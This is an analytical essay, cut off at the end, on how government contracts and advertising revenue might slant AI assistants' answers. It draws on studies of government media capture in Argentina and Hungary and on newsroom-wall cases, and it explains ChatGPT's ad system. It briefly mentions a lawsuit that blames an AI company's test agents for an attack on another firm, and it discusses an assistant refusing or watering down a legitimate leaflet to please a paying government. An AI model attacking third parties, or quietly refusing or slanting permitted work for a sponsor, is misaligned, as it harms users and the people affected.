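# Keeping government advertising and contract revenue from shaping an AI company's assistant behavior

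## How an assistant's behavior is set and how governments pay AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies offer AI chatbots to the public and sell the same technology to governments. The public product, called the assistant from here on, explains government policy to people and helps them write complaints and speeches about it, though it sometimes declines to. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). These companies earn money from governments while informing the people those governments govern, and the worry is that this revenue could influence what their assistants tell people.

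A health ministry might pay an AI company for chatbot licenses for its civil servants. A month before the contract is up for renewal, a woman whose local hospital the ministry plans to close might ask the company's public assistant for a one-page leaflet arguing that the ministry misled the town about costs. The assistant could write a forceful leaflet, write a weak one with an unrequested paragraph of the ministry's reasons, or refuse and mention a rule about political content.

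If she gets a refusal, she can't tell whether it came from an accident of training, a rule that applies to every government, or a decision by someone at the company to avoid annoying the ministry that month. Telling these apart starts with knowing where a company sets its assistant's behavior and who can change it.

### Where a company sets behavior

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Research staff choose the collection, and changing it has an effect only when the company trains another model, which takes months. Staff then teach the model how to behave, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. This stage, called post-training, takes less time, but outsiders usually learn only that a new version exists.

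Some companies write down the behavior they aim for in post-training. OpenAI calls its policy the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from several departments approves the final text. Legal, communications and global affairs staff give input alongside researchers. OpenAI also files news of its government deals under "Global Affairs", as with *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* in December 2026, so people close to those deals may well have a say in the policy. Having a say doesn't give them a veto, and there are good reasons to include someone who knows how foreign governments work, but a revenue interest could enter this way. It could also enter through one of the three goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which is to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal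 and reputational harm, because an angry government can cause both.

The Model Spec is public and dated, so anyone can compare versions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on August 18, 2026 that covered teenagers' relationships with the assistant and the handling of false premises, plus "a few other small changes". But outsiders cannot determine the model's behavior from the text. OpenAI writes the document to describe models up to three months ahead of the current ones, and concedes that training can lag behind it, accidentally teach something that contradicts it, or miss unusual cases. The woman's refusal could therefore contradict the written policy even if no one intended it to.

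The remaining layers sit around the trained model, and staff can change them much faster. The system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, takes minutes to edit. In 2025, edits to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's assistant, changed its political answers without new training. Users normally can't see a system prompt unless the company publishes it or someone gets the model to reveal it. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products, including ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity.

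Filters are separate programs that block certain requests or answers, and users often notice them. In 2024 users found that ChatGPT would not discuss certain named people, including the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain, though adding a middle initial was enough to get an answer. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, describes this case in *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), its analysis of an executive order on "woke AI" in federal purchasing. The institute worries more about less noticeable methods, such as instructing a model to take a position, training it on slanted material, or having it treat a favored source as authoritative. Favoring a source matters most when an assistant searches the web before it answers, because users can see the links it cites but not the ranking that put a ministry's press release above a local newspaper.

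The last layer is the usage rules, which tell customers what they may do with the product. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans campaign messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A ministry is none of these, and one leaflet is hardly "scaled". OpenAI also expressly allows help with speeches and slogans that a person will deliver. On a plain reading, the woman should get her leaflet. A stricter reader could object that she will print two thousand copies, that the minister is standing for re-election, that advocacy "may be direct or implied", or that the separate ban on lobbying applies. This layer deserves attention because both readings are defensible, so a company could move from the generous one to the strict one without changing the rule's wording.

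The table compares the layers. The row on behavior policy is based on OpenAI's description of who decides its own policy. The other rows give rough times and the usual division of work, which varies between companies.

| Layer | Who usually decides | Time to change | What an outsider sees | Can the change stay with one customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Research staff | Months | Almost nothing | Only with a separate model |
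| Post-training | Research staff, with safety and policy staff | Weeks to months | A new version, seldom the reason for it | Only with a separately trained version |
| Behavior policy | At OpenAI, a group from many departments | Days to edit, up to months to reach the model | The full text, where the company publishes it | Partly, through defaults that customers can override |
| System prompt | Product staff, or the customer for its own version | Minutes | Usually nothing | Yes |
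| Filters | Safety and product staff | Hours to days | Odd, abrupt refusals | Yes |
| Search sources | Search and product staff | Days | The links, not the ranking | Yes |
| Usage rules | Policy and legal staff | Days | The text, not how staff apply it | Yes, by contract |

### What governments pay for

Agency licenses are the most straightforward kind of government revenue. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates them for the whole federal government. In August 2025, GSA announced an agreement under which Anthropic offered its assistant Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025). OpenAI had a similar deal at $1 per agency, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. On September 10, 2026, GSA announced a 27-month agreement to replace the OpenAI deal from October 1. It charges agencies for what they use, at half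 price, with no minimum order, and state, local and tribal governments can join. OpenAI is waiving a license fee of $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. More than a million government employees already had access, FedScoop reported, and the new deal extends it to about 23 million.

The $1 deals earned the companies almost nothing, but the companies could hope that civil servants would get used to the product and that a paid contract would follow. GSA similarly describes the early deals as a chance for agencies to try the technology before committing. A government's share of a company's current revenue, the usual measure of dependence, can therefore understate its leverage. A customer with no minimum spend can also punish a supplier without canceling anything, by using a rival's product instead.

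Different parts of a government can also act independently. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* that California agreed to a half-price ChatGPT deal in December 2026, weeks after its attorney general had sued OpenAI. In the suit, the attorney general accuses the company of misleading the public about its testing and blames its test agents for an attack on another AI firm, Hugging Face. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the view that a state bases all its purchases on its grievances.

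Defense agreements involve larger sums. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The Brennan Center regards the agreements mainly as a way into bigger, multiyear contracts.

In a national deal, a government arranges access for its population instead of its staff. OpenAI (2026) announced the first such deal on May 16, 2026, offering ChatGPT Plus, a paid tier, to all citizens of Malta. People get a free year after they finish an AI literacy course designed by the University of Malta, according to The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026). Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, described a more ambitious plan, a tender for a free chatbot and public-service agent that is to run through 2030, with half the models required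 to be domestic.

That leaves advertising, which for decades was the main way governments paid newspapers. Assistants have only recently begun to carry ads. ChatGPT showed its first ads to US users on February 9, 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, OpenAI put its ad business at $1 billion a year, with tens of thousands of advertisers.

No government is known to have advertised in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on November 20, bans ads from government bodies and "government-affiliated entities", including public service announcements. The ban covers only ChatGPT and applies "currently", and OpenAI expects to admit more categories of ads over time. OpenAI also doesn't define affiliation. It welcomes travel ads, so it is unclear whether a state-owned airline or a national tourist board could advertise. For now, government advertising in ChatGPT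 is only a potential source of influence, and the current questions concern contracts.

### Three routes from money to behavior

Money could reach the assistant by an explicit term, by a threat or reward, or by anticipatory compliance.

An explicit term is a contract condition on how the model behaves. The clearest recent example is the phrase "any lawful use". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, traces it to a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put such language into its AI contracts. In effect, suppliers would have to drop any of their own restrictions that go beyond the law. GSA has drafted a related clause for civilian purchases. These terms push toward fewer refusals in the government's own use of the model. They also leave a written record, though the public may not get to read it. When OpenAI amended its Pentagon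 agreement in March 2026, people learned the new wording from a memo that chief executive Sam Altman posted on X.

A government can threaten or reward an AI company without putting anything in a contract. After Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk on February 27, 2026, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Tillipman recounts that Altman later told employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want." Every other supplier could see that Anthropic had lost government business by refusing and that OpenAI had gained it.

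Employees and users pushed in the other direction during the same episode. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI changed its terms after the backlash. A company that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions and consumer advertising can lose business if its users find out that it appears obedient to a government. The dispute shows that a government will use its purchasing power to get an AI company to change its rules, but it concerned military uses, and nobody involved asked for a change in what Claude tells the public.

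In anticipatory compliance, a company changes its assistant's behavior without being asked. For example, someone at the company who knows that a renewal is close and remembers how another supplier fared might decide that the campaigning rule should also cover leaflets about ministries. That person may sincerely think of this as caution. In August 2025, days after the executive order, the Brennan Center predicted that fear of retaliation would be enough to make some companies comply, though it also thought they might get by with talk of neutrality and change little in their models. This route is the hardest of the three to prove or rule out, because the only evidence may be a change in the assistant's answers, which can vary for many innocent reasons.

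### The ministry's version and everyone else's

Much of what a government wants from an AI supplier is ordinary. The health ministry may want its staff's chatbot to decline party-political work, quote the ministry's guidance before other sources and keep patient data inside the country. It may also want the chatbot to decline to help staff write leaflets against the ministry during work hours. Any large employer could ask for the same things, and they leave the woman with the hospital leaflet no worse off.

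The problem starts with spillover, when a change made for a government customer, or because of one, also alters the public assistant. Whether this happens depends largely on which layer the company changes. The Brennan Center predicted that a student asking ChatGPT about climate change would get much the same slanted answers as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency. That follows if the company retrains the model they share, but not if it gives the agency its own system prompt or filters. OpenAI already lets customers override the Model Spec's defaults on tone, format and even point of view, though not its hard safety rules. Tillipman describes another layer in the Pentagon deal, a "safety stack" of classifiers, or automatic checks, that OpenAI runs around the model and can update on its own.

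A company can usually satisfy an ordinary customer without changing the product everyone else uses. This is harder when the customer objects to something the model learned in training, such as a habit of refusing certain requests. The company must then either pay for a second version and keep testing it, or change the shared one, which is cheaper. Product names don't show which it chose. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with GSA listed "Claude for Government", which could be a separately trained model or the usual one on a more secure server. OpenAI told agencies they would get GPT-6 Astra, a model from its general line.

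A government contract can improve the assistant for everyone, as when a ministry reports that it gives the wrong deadline for a benefit and the company corrects the error. The contract becomes a concern when it changes how the assistant treats the government that pays. For example, the assistant might refuse to write a leaflet criticizing that ministry but agree to write the same leaflet about another one.

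The distinction is harder to apply to national deals, where the government is the customer and the public is the user. A Maltese citizen whose government arranged a free year of ChatGPT Plus is using the ordinary product, and may well use it to write against that government. South Korea is commissioning a chatbot for its entire population, so it can put requirements into the tender that would be unremarkable in a tool for civil servants. For example, a requirement to put official guidance first is good practice when someone asks how to renew a passport, but if someone asked whether the health ministry had misled a town, the answer would begin with the ministry's own account.

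## What government advertising did to newspapers

Newspapers have taken government money for much longer than AI companies have. Their back issues survive, so researchers can compare what a paper earned from a government with what it printed about that government. Economists use the term "media capture" when a government controls coverage through payments, favors or threats instead of formal censorship.

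### Four newspapers in Argentina

In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) studied Argentina's four main newspapers from April 1998 to December 2007. Clarín and La Nación had by far the most readers. Página 12 was a smaller, left-leaning paper, and Ámbito Financiero was a smaller, right-leaning financial paper. Most government advertising went through Télam, the state news agency, whose officials answered to the president's office and were almost free to choose which papers to advertise in.

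A research assistant measured how much of each front page dealt with corruption scandals in the sitting national government. A paper that gave half its front page to a scandal on four days of a month scored 2 for that month. The average score was only about 0.5. For advertising, the two economists relied mostly on monthly spending figures that an Argentine NGO had requested from the government. They then estimated an equation of this form:

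coverage = α × advertising + paper-and-president effect + month effect + error

The two effects in the middle are fixed effects, which remove differences that would otherwise distort the comparison. The month effect removes anything that affected all four papers at once, such as an unusually big scandal. The paper-and-president effect removes each paper's usual attitude to each president, since Página 12 was likely to be kinder to a left-wing president than Ámbito was. The number α then depends on changes over time for the same paper and president, such as whether Clarín gave President Néstor Kirchner's scandals less space in months when the government bought more ads in Clarín than usual.

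On average, the papers gave scandals less space in months when they received more government advertising. An increase of one standard deviation in advertising (0.26 million pesos at 2000 prices) was associated with 0.23 of a front page less corruption coverage per month. That is 18 percent of a standard deviation in coverage, and nearly half of the average paper's monthly coverage. The estimate is more than twice as large without the paper-and-president effects, so much of the raw correlation comes from governments advertising in papers that already favored them.

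Advertising had no significant relationship with coverage of scandals in the police, the church or the trade unions, which suggests that the pattern is specific to stories about the government. It also had no robust relationship with how often a paper broke a scandal or how many scandals it ignored after others had reported them. The papers still ran the stories but gave them less space. This is closer to the weak leaflet in the hospital example than to the refusal, and anyone who only counted refusals would miss it.

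The result is less solid than the main estimate suggests. If the model allows each newspaper's attitude to each president to drift over time, the estimate shrinks by about 40 percent and is significant only at the 10 percent level. When Di Tella and Franceschelli split the data by president, only the Kirchner years show a clear relationship, although those years supply almost half the observations.

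### Payment for silence or reward for friendliness

None of this shows that government advertising caused papers to print fewer scandals, and Di Tella and Franceschelli don't claim that it does. The government may have avoided placing its ads next to corruption stories. Or scandals may have sold more papers, so that private advertisers bought up the space. A paper could also become friendlier to a president partway through a term, print fewer scandals for that reason, and receive more ads as a reward. The fixed effects control for a paper's average friendliness under a president, but not for changes in that friendliness during the term.

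To tell whether government advertising buys silence or rewards newspapers that are already friendly, a researcher needs advertising that changes for reasons unrelated to coverage. Ideally, the government would assign its ads by lottery. Without that, it helps to know whether advertising or coverage changed first. In Di Tella and Franceschelli's tests, past advertising helped to predict coverage, but past coverage did not help to predict advertising, which suggests that newspapers were reacting to the money. But in their main equation, the previous month's advertising added nothing once they had included the current month's, so I wouldn't put much weight on the timing.

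In a provincial case, the coverage came before the change in advertising. In December 2002 the newspaper Río Negro covered a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén, and the province punished it by withdrawing nearly all its advertising that same month. Argentina's Supreme Court later ruled against the province.

In *How government money can corrupt the press* (Nieman Lab, 2009), Di Tella said it isn't very important whether government money leads to favorable coverage or favorable coverage attracts the money, because either one indicates a press that isn't independent. That is a reasonable judgment of Argentina's newspapers, but for an AI company the direction determines which remedy could work. Internal rules might stop a sales team from softening the assistant's answers to win a contract, but they can't stop a government from giving its contracts to whichever company already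 has the most agreeable assistant.

### When the owner changed sides in Hungary

*Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) came closer to establishing cause by examining sudden changes in an outlet's ownership or in its owner's relationship with the government. The 2017 draft compared advertising by Hungarian state-owned firms, such as the national lottery and utilities, with advertising by private firms. If state-owned firms chose a newspaper only for its readers, private firms should have wanted to reach those readers too.

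In 2011 a business partner of Lajos Simicska, who had been Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's college roommate, bought Metropol, a free tabloid available in subway stations. Within a month, its share of state firms' newspaper advertising rose from 20 to 50 percent. Private firms barely changed what they spent there, and the paper's readership is unlikely to have changed that quickly. Simicska's group had also bought several billboard companies, whose share of state firms' billboard spending rose from about 30 percent to over 80 percent after Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election. Billboards have no editorial line, so the state can't have been rewarding friendly coverage there.

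Simicska and Orbán fell out publicly in February 2015. Within a few months, the share of state firms' newspaper advertising that went to Simicska's two dailies dropped from above 60 percent to below 20. Szeidl and Szucs searched newspapers' websites for articles on a list of known corruption scandals. The share of such articles in Magyar Nemzet, Simicska's political daily, rose by 1.25 percentage points relative to Magyar Hírlap, a smaller right-wing paper that the quarrel didn't affect. Magyar Nemzet ended up giving corruption about 70 percent more space than Magyar Hírlap.

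The opposite happened at Origo, one of the country's two biggest news sites, after a business group with ties to an Orbán ally bought it in 2016. State firms shifted their advertising toward Origo by 49 to 61 percentage points relative to private firms, depending on the calculation. The share of Origo's articles that covered corruption fell by 1.65 percentage points relative to that of its main rival, Index.

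This is much stronger evidence than the Argentine correlation that the ad money wasn't allocated for ordinary market reasons. But it doesn't isolate the money's effect on coverage, because the owner's loyalties changed at the same time. Simicska might have been angry enough to print the scandals even if the ads had continued, and several of Magyar Nemzet's top journalists resigned on the day of the break. The 2021 article tries to separate the two causes with a mathematical model of owners' choices, and finds that ideology and the exchange of favors both mattered. That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, but I find it plausible.

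The 2021 article also describes how targeted advertising can more slowly change who owns the press, even if existing owners keep their views, because it makes a newspaper more profitable for an investor with government connections. By 2024, up to 90 percent of state advertising revenue went to pro-Fidesz outlets, according to a watchdog study cited in Fortune's *How Hungary's prime minister Viktor Orbán used a sprawling media empire* (2024). Fidesz has since lost power, and the preferential advertising has largely disappeared, as State Media Monitor notes in *Magyar Hírlap*.

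### One large buyer or many small ones

Companies that advertise can get favorable coverage too. An earlier version of Di Tella and Franceschelli's paper (2009) describes two studies of this. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006) found that three American personal finance publications were more likely to recommend mutual funds that had advertised with them, even after accounting for the funds' characteristics, but found no such pattern in two national newspapers. Readers probably lost little, because the favored funds later performed about as well as others. Gambaro and Puglisi (2009) found that Italian newspapers ran more articles mentioning companies that bought more ads, especially when those companies had also issued press releases. An AI assistant might similarly rely on a ministry's press release without anyone having told it to hide a fact.

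But advertising has also helped newspapers break away from politicians. *Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova 2011) studied US newspapers in the 1880s, when most were openly Republican or Democratic. Parties supported their papers partly with public money. Cities had to publish new laws in local newspapers, and city council politicians chose which papers got the work. Brooklyn set aside up to $100,000 (about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars) for four official party papers. These printing contracts resemble AI contracts more closely than advertising does, since the city was buying a service it needed and could still choose a friendly supplier.

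Petrova's 2009 working paper covers 7,319 newspapers. A rise of one standard deviation in local advertising rates made a newspaper 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent of both parties. Prosperous towns might want independent papers for other reasons, so Petrova also looked at local rules in Massachusetts that restricted outdoor advertising and pushed advertisers toward newspapers. The scandal that set off a wave of such rules, over a medicine ad painted on a rock near Niagara Falls, had little to do with local politics. The estimated effect was in the same direction but much larger, at 44 to 73 points. Petrova suggests that measurement error explains the gap, but I would trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

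"Independent" here means that editors could print what they wanted, though many of them were still biased. Private money was not always enough to make papers independent. County seats, where county governments sat and awarded printing contracts, had fewer independent papers than other towns in the same county, despite higher advertising rates.

The Argentine and American findings are compatible if the effect of advertising depends on who is buying it. An American paper that offended one shopkeeper in 1885 could sell the space to another. In Argentina, officials at one agency controlled a large budget and could move it from paper to paper each month. By the same reasoning, an AI company with tens of thousands of advertisers and many paying subscribers would risk less by annoying a government than one that depends on public contracts.

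Di Tella and Franceschelli suggest taking away officials' discretion over advertising, for instance by dividing it among papers according to past circulation. That wouldn't work well for AI contracts, because an agency has good reason to choose the product that suits it best.

### What it costs to silence everyone

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the grabbing hand*, asked when a government can afford to keep a scandal out of every outlet. Their model has a politician in office, several media outlets, and voters who would remove a politician they knew to be bad. If the politician is bad, the outlets may obtain proof, and the politician can then offer each one money to stay silent. An outlet accepts if the money is worth at least as much as the audience it would win with the story. One outlet that publishes is enough to inform the voters, so the politician gains nothing by silencing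 only some of them.

Call the number of outlets n. An outlet that publishes alone earns extra audience revenue of a. Each dollar of benefit to an outlet costs the government τ dollars, because roundabout payments are wasteful. Staying in office is worth r to the politician. The government can silence every outlet only if

n × τ × a ≤ r

If 40 papers all ran the story, they would share the extra readers, and each would gain little. But if 39 have agreed to keep quiet, the last one would get all those readers by running it. The government therefore has to pay every paper as though it were the only one with the story, and each additional paper adds the full τ × a to the total cost.

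Suppose the politician values staying in office at $300 million, and each dollar delivered costs the government $2. The figure for Hungary is about $1.90 in Szeidl and Szucs's 2017 draft. The amounts below are invented, but they show how much depends on a.

| Case | Firms | Gain from being the only one to tell | Cost of silencing all | Affordable at $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many newspapers | 40 | $5 million | $400 million | No |
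| A few assistants, same gain | 5 | $5 million | $50 million | Yes |
| A few assistants, and many users switch to the honest one | 5 | $50 million | $500 million | No |
| A few assistants, and users hardly notice | 5 | $0.5 million | $5 million | Yes |

All else being equal, a handful of assistants would be much cheaper to silence than 40 newspapers. The relevant number is how many independent decision-makers there are. According to Fortune, the owners of nearly 500 pro-government Hungarian outlets gave them to a single foundation run by Orbán loyalists in 2018, which left hundreds of titles but far fewer people to bargain with. Similarly, ten chatbots that use the same company's model give little protection against a change to that model.

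The last two rows of the table depend on whether users would notice. In Argentina, readers seem to have cared. For Clarín and La Nación, one more front page of corruption coverage in a month was associated with about 1.8 million more copies sold. In a rough calculation that treats their correlations as causes, Di Tella and Franceschelli found that it took 1.15 million pesos of government advertising to remove one front page of coverage, while the paper lost about 2.07 million pesos in sales. The trade made financial sense only if the paper saved at least 0.51 pesos, nearly half the cover price, on each copy it no longer had to print and distribute. A user who gets a slightly softened answer from an AI assistant probably won't know, so the company may lose almost nothing.

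Each dollar of revenue may also cost the government less when it goes to an AI company. A ministry that needs chatbots anyway can choose the friendlier of two equally good suppliers at no extra cost. But it can't give the same contract to every company, which limits how many it can win over this way.

The model assumes that a story reaches everyone once any outlet publishes it, an assumption that fits assistants badly. Di Tella and Franceschelli point out that some people may read only one newspaper. Plenty of people probably ask only one assistant, so a government could gain by influencing a single company. If a third of voters relied on that company's assistant, changing its answers might be worth up to $100 million to the politician in the example, however many honest rivals the company had.

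Assistants rarely break stories, so a government would still have to silence the newspapers to bury a scandal completely. But it could get an AI company to have its assistant give less help to people who want to understand the scandal or complain about it.

### How far the comparison holds

A newspaper's front page is public and the same for every reader, so rivals notice when it plays down a scandal, and economists can measure the coverage years later. An assistant answers in private and words its answers differently each time, so the woman with the weak leaflet has nothing to compare hers with. This makes quiet changes safer for the company, but assistants are also easier to experiment on. Anyone can ask an assistant for the same leaflet about two governments, as many times as they like. There is no way to run the same test on Clarín's front page from October 1998, because it can't be reprinted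 with a different president in office.

Slanting an AI assistant may require fewer people to cooperate than slanting a newspaper. Capturing the Hungarian press required government allies to buy outlets and editors to leave, and journalists often protested publicly. When the lead editor of Index lost the job under political pressure in 2020, nearly the entire staff resigned, Fortune reports. A newspaper's staff also have to play down each new scandal, while a single edit to an assistant's system prompt can affect every user within minutes and keep working without further effort. Employees might still object, though the company could make the change before most of them knew about it. But a broad edit might also affect unrelated answers, which would make it easier for users to notice.

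A large AI company may depend on government money far less than some Argentine media outlets did, which is probably the most reassuring difference between them. Government agencies supplied about 75 percent of media outlets' advertising income in the province of Tierra del Fuego, and 29 percent of Página 12's in April 2004. The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI has a $200 million ceiling. Even if the department spent all of that in one year, it would equal a fifth of what OpenAI says it brings in annually from advertising alone.

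A small share of income does not fully protect a newspaper, though. The state supplied less than 5 percent of Clarín's advertising, yet Clarín still gave corruption significantly less space when government advertising rose. The relationship was much weaker than at Ámbito, and La Nación, with a similarly small share, showed no significant relationship. But Clarín's owner had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Di Tella and Franceschelli cite a report in *The Economist* that Congress had passed a law protecting the company from a takeover by its foreign creditors, and that the government had extended its cable television licenses for ten years. Their measure of influence does not include these benefits.

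Private customers may also withdraw when the government does. When Argentine officials refused to advertise in Noticias, a magazine critical of the government, it sued, and its editor said that private advertising then fell by half even though circulation was growing. A figure for an AI company's government revenue would similarly exclude revenue from any private customers who might leave because a government did.

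## Keeping advertising apart from content, in newsrooms and in assistants

Newspapers that depend on advertising have usually tried to protect their coverage by separating the people who sell ads from those who write and edit. Journalists call this separation the wall. OpenAI now promises a similar separation for ChatGPT. Newspapers' experience shows where this separation tends to fail, and recent experiments show how language models behave when their instructions favor a sponsor.

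### The parts of the newsroom wall

A newsroom's first safeguard against advertiser influence is separate reporting lines. Reporters answer to an editor and ad salespeople answer to an advertising director, so a salesperson whose client is angry about a story has no authority over it. Both lines lead to the publisher or chief executive, who is responsible for both the journalism and the profits and can usually get around the other safeguards.

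Advertisers also don't get to read stories before publication. A paper may tell an airline that a travel supplement is coming so that the airline can buy space in it, but the paper shouldn't add that one of the articles is about the airline's delays. An advertiser who learns this before publication can threaten to cancel while the editor can still change the text.

Editors have no sales targets. If half of an editor's bonus depended on advertising, the editor would know which stories would lose advertising revenue without anyone having to name an advertiser.

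Labels such as "Advertisement" identify material that a company paid for, but they do nothing about stories that the paper shortened or dropped to keep an advertiser happy.

Some papers also employ an ombudsman or a standards editor, who takes readers' complaints and can investigate colleagues. This job is easy to cut when money is short. The Washington Post gave up its ombudsman in 2013, and The New York Times gave up its public editor in 2017.

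### The Los Angeles Times and the Staples Center

On October 10, 1999, the Los Angeles Times devoted a 168-page issue of its Sunday magazine to the Staples Center, a new sports arena. The paper was one of the arena's sponsors, and its business side had agreed to split the profit from the issue with the arena. The issue brought in about $2 million in advertising. Neither the readers nor the journalists who wrote the articles knew about the deal.

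When the arrangement became public a few weeks later, more than 300 of the paper's journalists signed a petition protesting it. The publisher, Kathryn Downing, who had come to the job without newspaper experience, apologized and admitted she had misunderstood the paper's editorial principles. Mark Willes, the chief executive of the parent company, had spent the previous two years bringing the business and editorial sides closer, partly by pairing section editors with business managers.

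The writers could hardly have slanted their articles to suit a deal they had never heard of. In that narrow sense, the separation between advertising and editorial worked, but it also kept the people most likely to object from finding out. The damage was that the paper had a hidden financial interest in the subject of a whole issue. In December 1999, the paper itself printed the fullest account, a 14-page investigation by its media critic, David Shaw. Few companies publish anything comparable about themselves, and Shaw could do it because criticizing the press was already his job at the paper.

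### The Telegraph and HSBC

In February 2015 the BBC, The Guardian and other outlets reported that HSBC's Swiss private bank had helped wealthy clients avoid tax. Peter Oborne, the chief political commentator of Britain's Daily Telegraph, found nothing about it in his own paper on the first day, six paragraphs on page two the next day, and seven paragraphs in the business pages the day after that. He called the coverage a fraud on readers in *Why I have resigned from the Telegraph*, published by the website openDemocracy that month.

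According to Oborne, HSBC suspended its advertising in the Telegraph after the paper investigated HSBC accounts in Jersey in 2012. Managers told reporters to destroy their material on the bank, he said, and from early 2013 the paper discouraged stories critical of it. The advertising returned after about a year. Oborne's sources said that the Telegraph's chief executive, Murdoch MacLennan, was determined to prevent criticism of the bank.

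The Telegraph called the attack unfounded and full of inaccuracy and innuendo. It said the distinction between advertising and editorial had always been fundamental to its business, and declined to discuss individual commercial relationships. In a later editorial it made no apology for its HSBC coverage and suggested that the BBC, The Guardian and the Labour Party had promoted the allegations for political reasons. It also promised to write guidelines on how its commercial and editorial staff should work together.

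Anyone with the back issues can check how little the Telegraph printed, but it is much harder to check why. Oborne relied largely on unnamed insiders, and a conservative paper might sincerely have thought its rivals were overplaying the story. The woman who gets a refusal from an AI assistant has the same difficulty working out the reason, with less evidence.

The two cases also differ in where the pressure came from. In Los Angeles, the business side made a deal without telling the journalists. At the Telegraph, if Oborne is right, the pressure came down through the editorial hierarchy from the one person in charge of both business and editorial, and separate departments don't protect against that kind of pressure.

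### How an ad gets into ChatGPT

ChatGPT shows ads on its free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems and the model can't see them by default. So if someone on the free plan asks for help with a potluck dinner, the model writes its reply without seeing any ads.

Meanwhile, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system uses the conversation to choose ads. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. A separate language model interprets the conversation and produces candidate ads. The system also filters out ads that are irrelevant, break a policy, repeat another ad or have used up their budget.

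An auction then picks the winner and sets the price. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls it a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. OpenAI doesn't publish the formula, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. If a grocery chain bids $3 per click and has a relevance score of 0.9, its weighted bid is 2.7. A car dealer that bids $5 with a relevance score of 0.4 has a weighted bid of 2.0 and loses. The grocery chain pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is 2.0 / 0.9, or about $2.22. The weighting favors ads that suit the conversation, so a rich advertiser can't get into every chat just by bidding more.

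A final check removes ads that are inappropriate or arrive too late. The winning ad appears below the reply, on a gray background with the word "Sponsored". Another model writes a neutral introduction to it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced tests of a second format, which shows ads while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image.

The model receives an ad only when a user chooses "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu, so that it can answer questions about the ad. OpenAI says that advertisers have no influence on those answers either.

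OpenAI calls the whole promise "answer independence". It wrote in its launch announcement that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. This is plausible for a single reply, because a model without access to advertisers' bids can't favor the highest bidder. That protection is stricter than a newspaper's, since an editor can always see who bought the ads.

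The separation works in only one direction, though, because the ad system reads the conversation, including the model's replies. A reply can therefore affect which ads compete and how much advertisers pay. An answer that suggests three things to buy probably brings in more ad revenue than one that suggests borrowing them from a neighbor.

### Who can advertise, and next to what

OpenAI bans ads from government bodies, as well as ads for or against political actors, elections, public policy and contested social issues. Neither a health ministry defending a hospital closure nor the campaign against it can buy a ChatGPT ad to make its case.

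Separate rules cover where ads may appear. OpenAI keeps them out of conversations that involve political advocacy, persuasion or campaigning, including on public policy. A passing mention of politics doesn't necessarily count. The woman who wants a leaflet against the ministry should therefore see no ads in that conversation, but someone who asks when the hospital's pharmacy opens might see some.

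These rules have changed several times. At launch in February 2026, OpenAI said that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, though it still blocks them in sensitive personal conversations. In September it made clear that it may refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. It could therefore refuse an ad to protect a commercial relationship, such as a publisher's ad for an exposé of a ministry that buys ChatGPT licenses.

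The program has also grown quickly, reaching the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea six months after the US launch. By late October, it covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported agreements with two companies whose software lets advertisers bid for space on many websites. Unused space matters for the wall between advertising and content because it gives a company a reason to relax its rules on what can fill it.

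The critics expect this. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, pointed out that OpenAI reserves the right to add new ad formats and ways for businesses to interact with users. In August, OpenAI said it would explore "more native" ways to do so, without explaining the phrase. In advertising, "native" usually means an ad that resembles the material around it. The blog post *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* describes how Google once put its search ads on a colored background, which faded to white over the years while the label shrank. None of this means OpenAI has broken its promise, but ad labels that work in 2026 may be gone by 2030.

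### What other companies do

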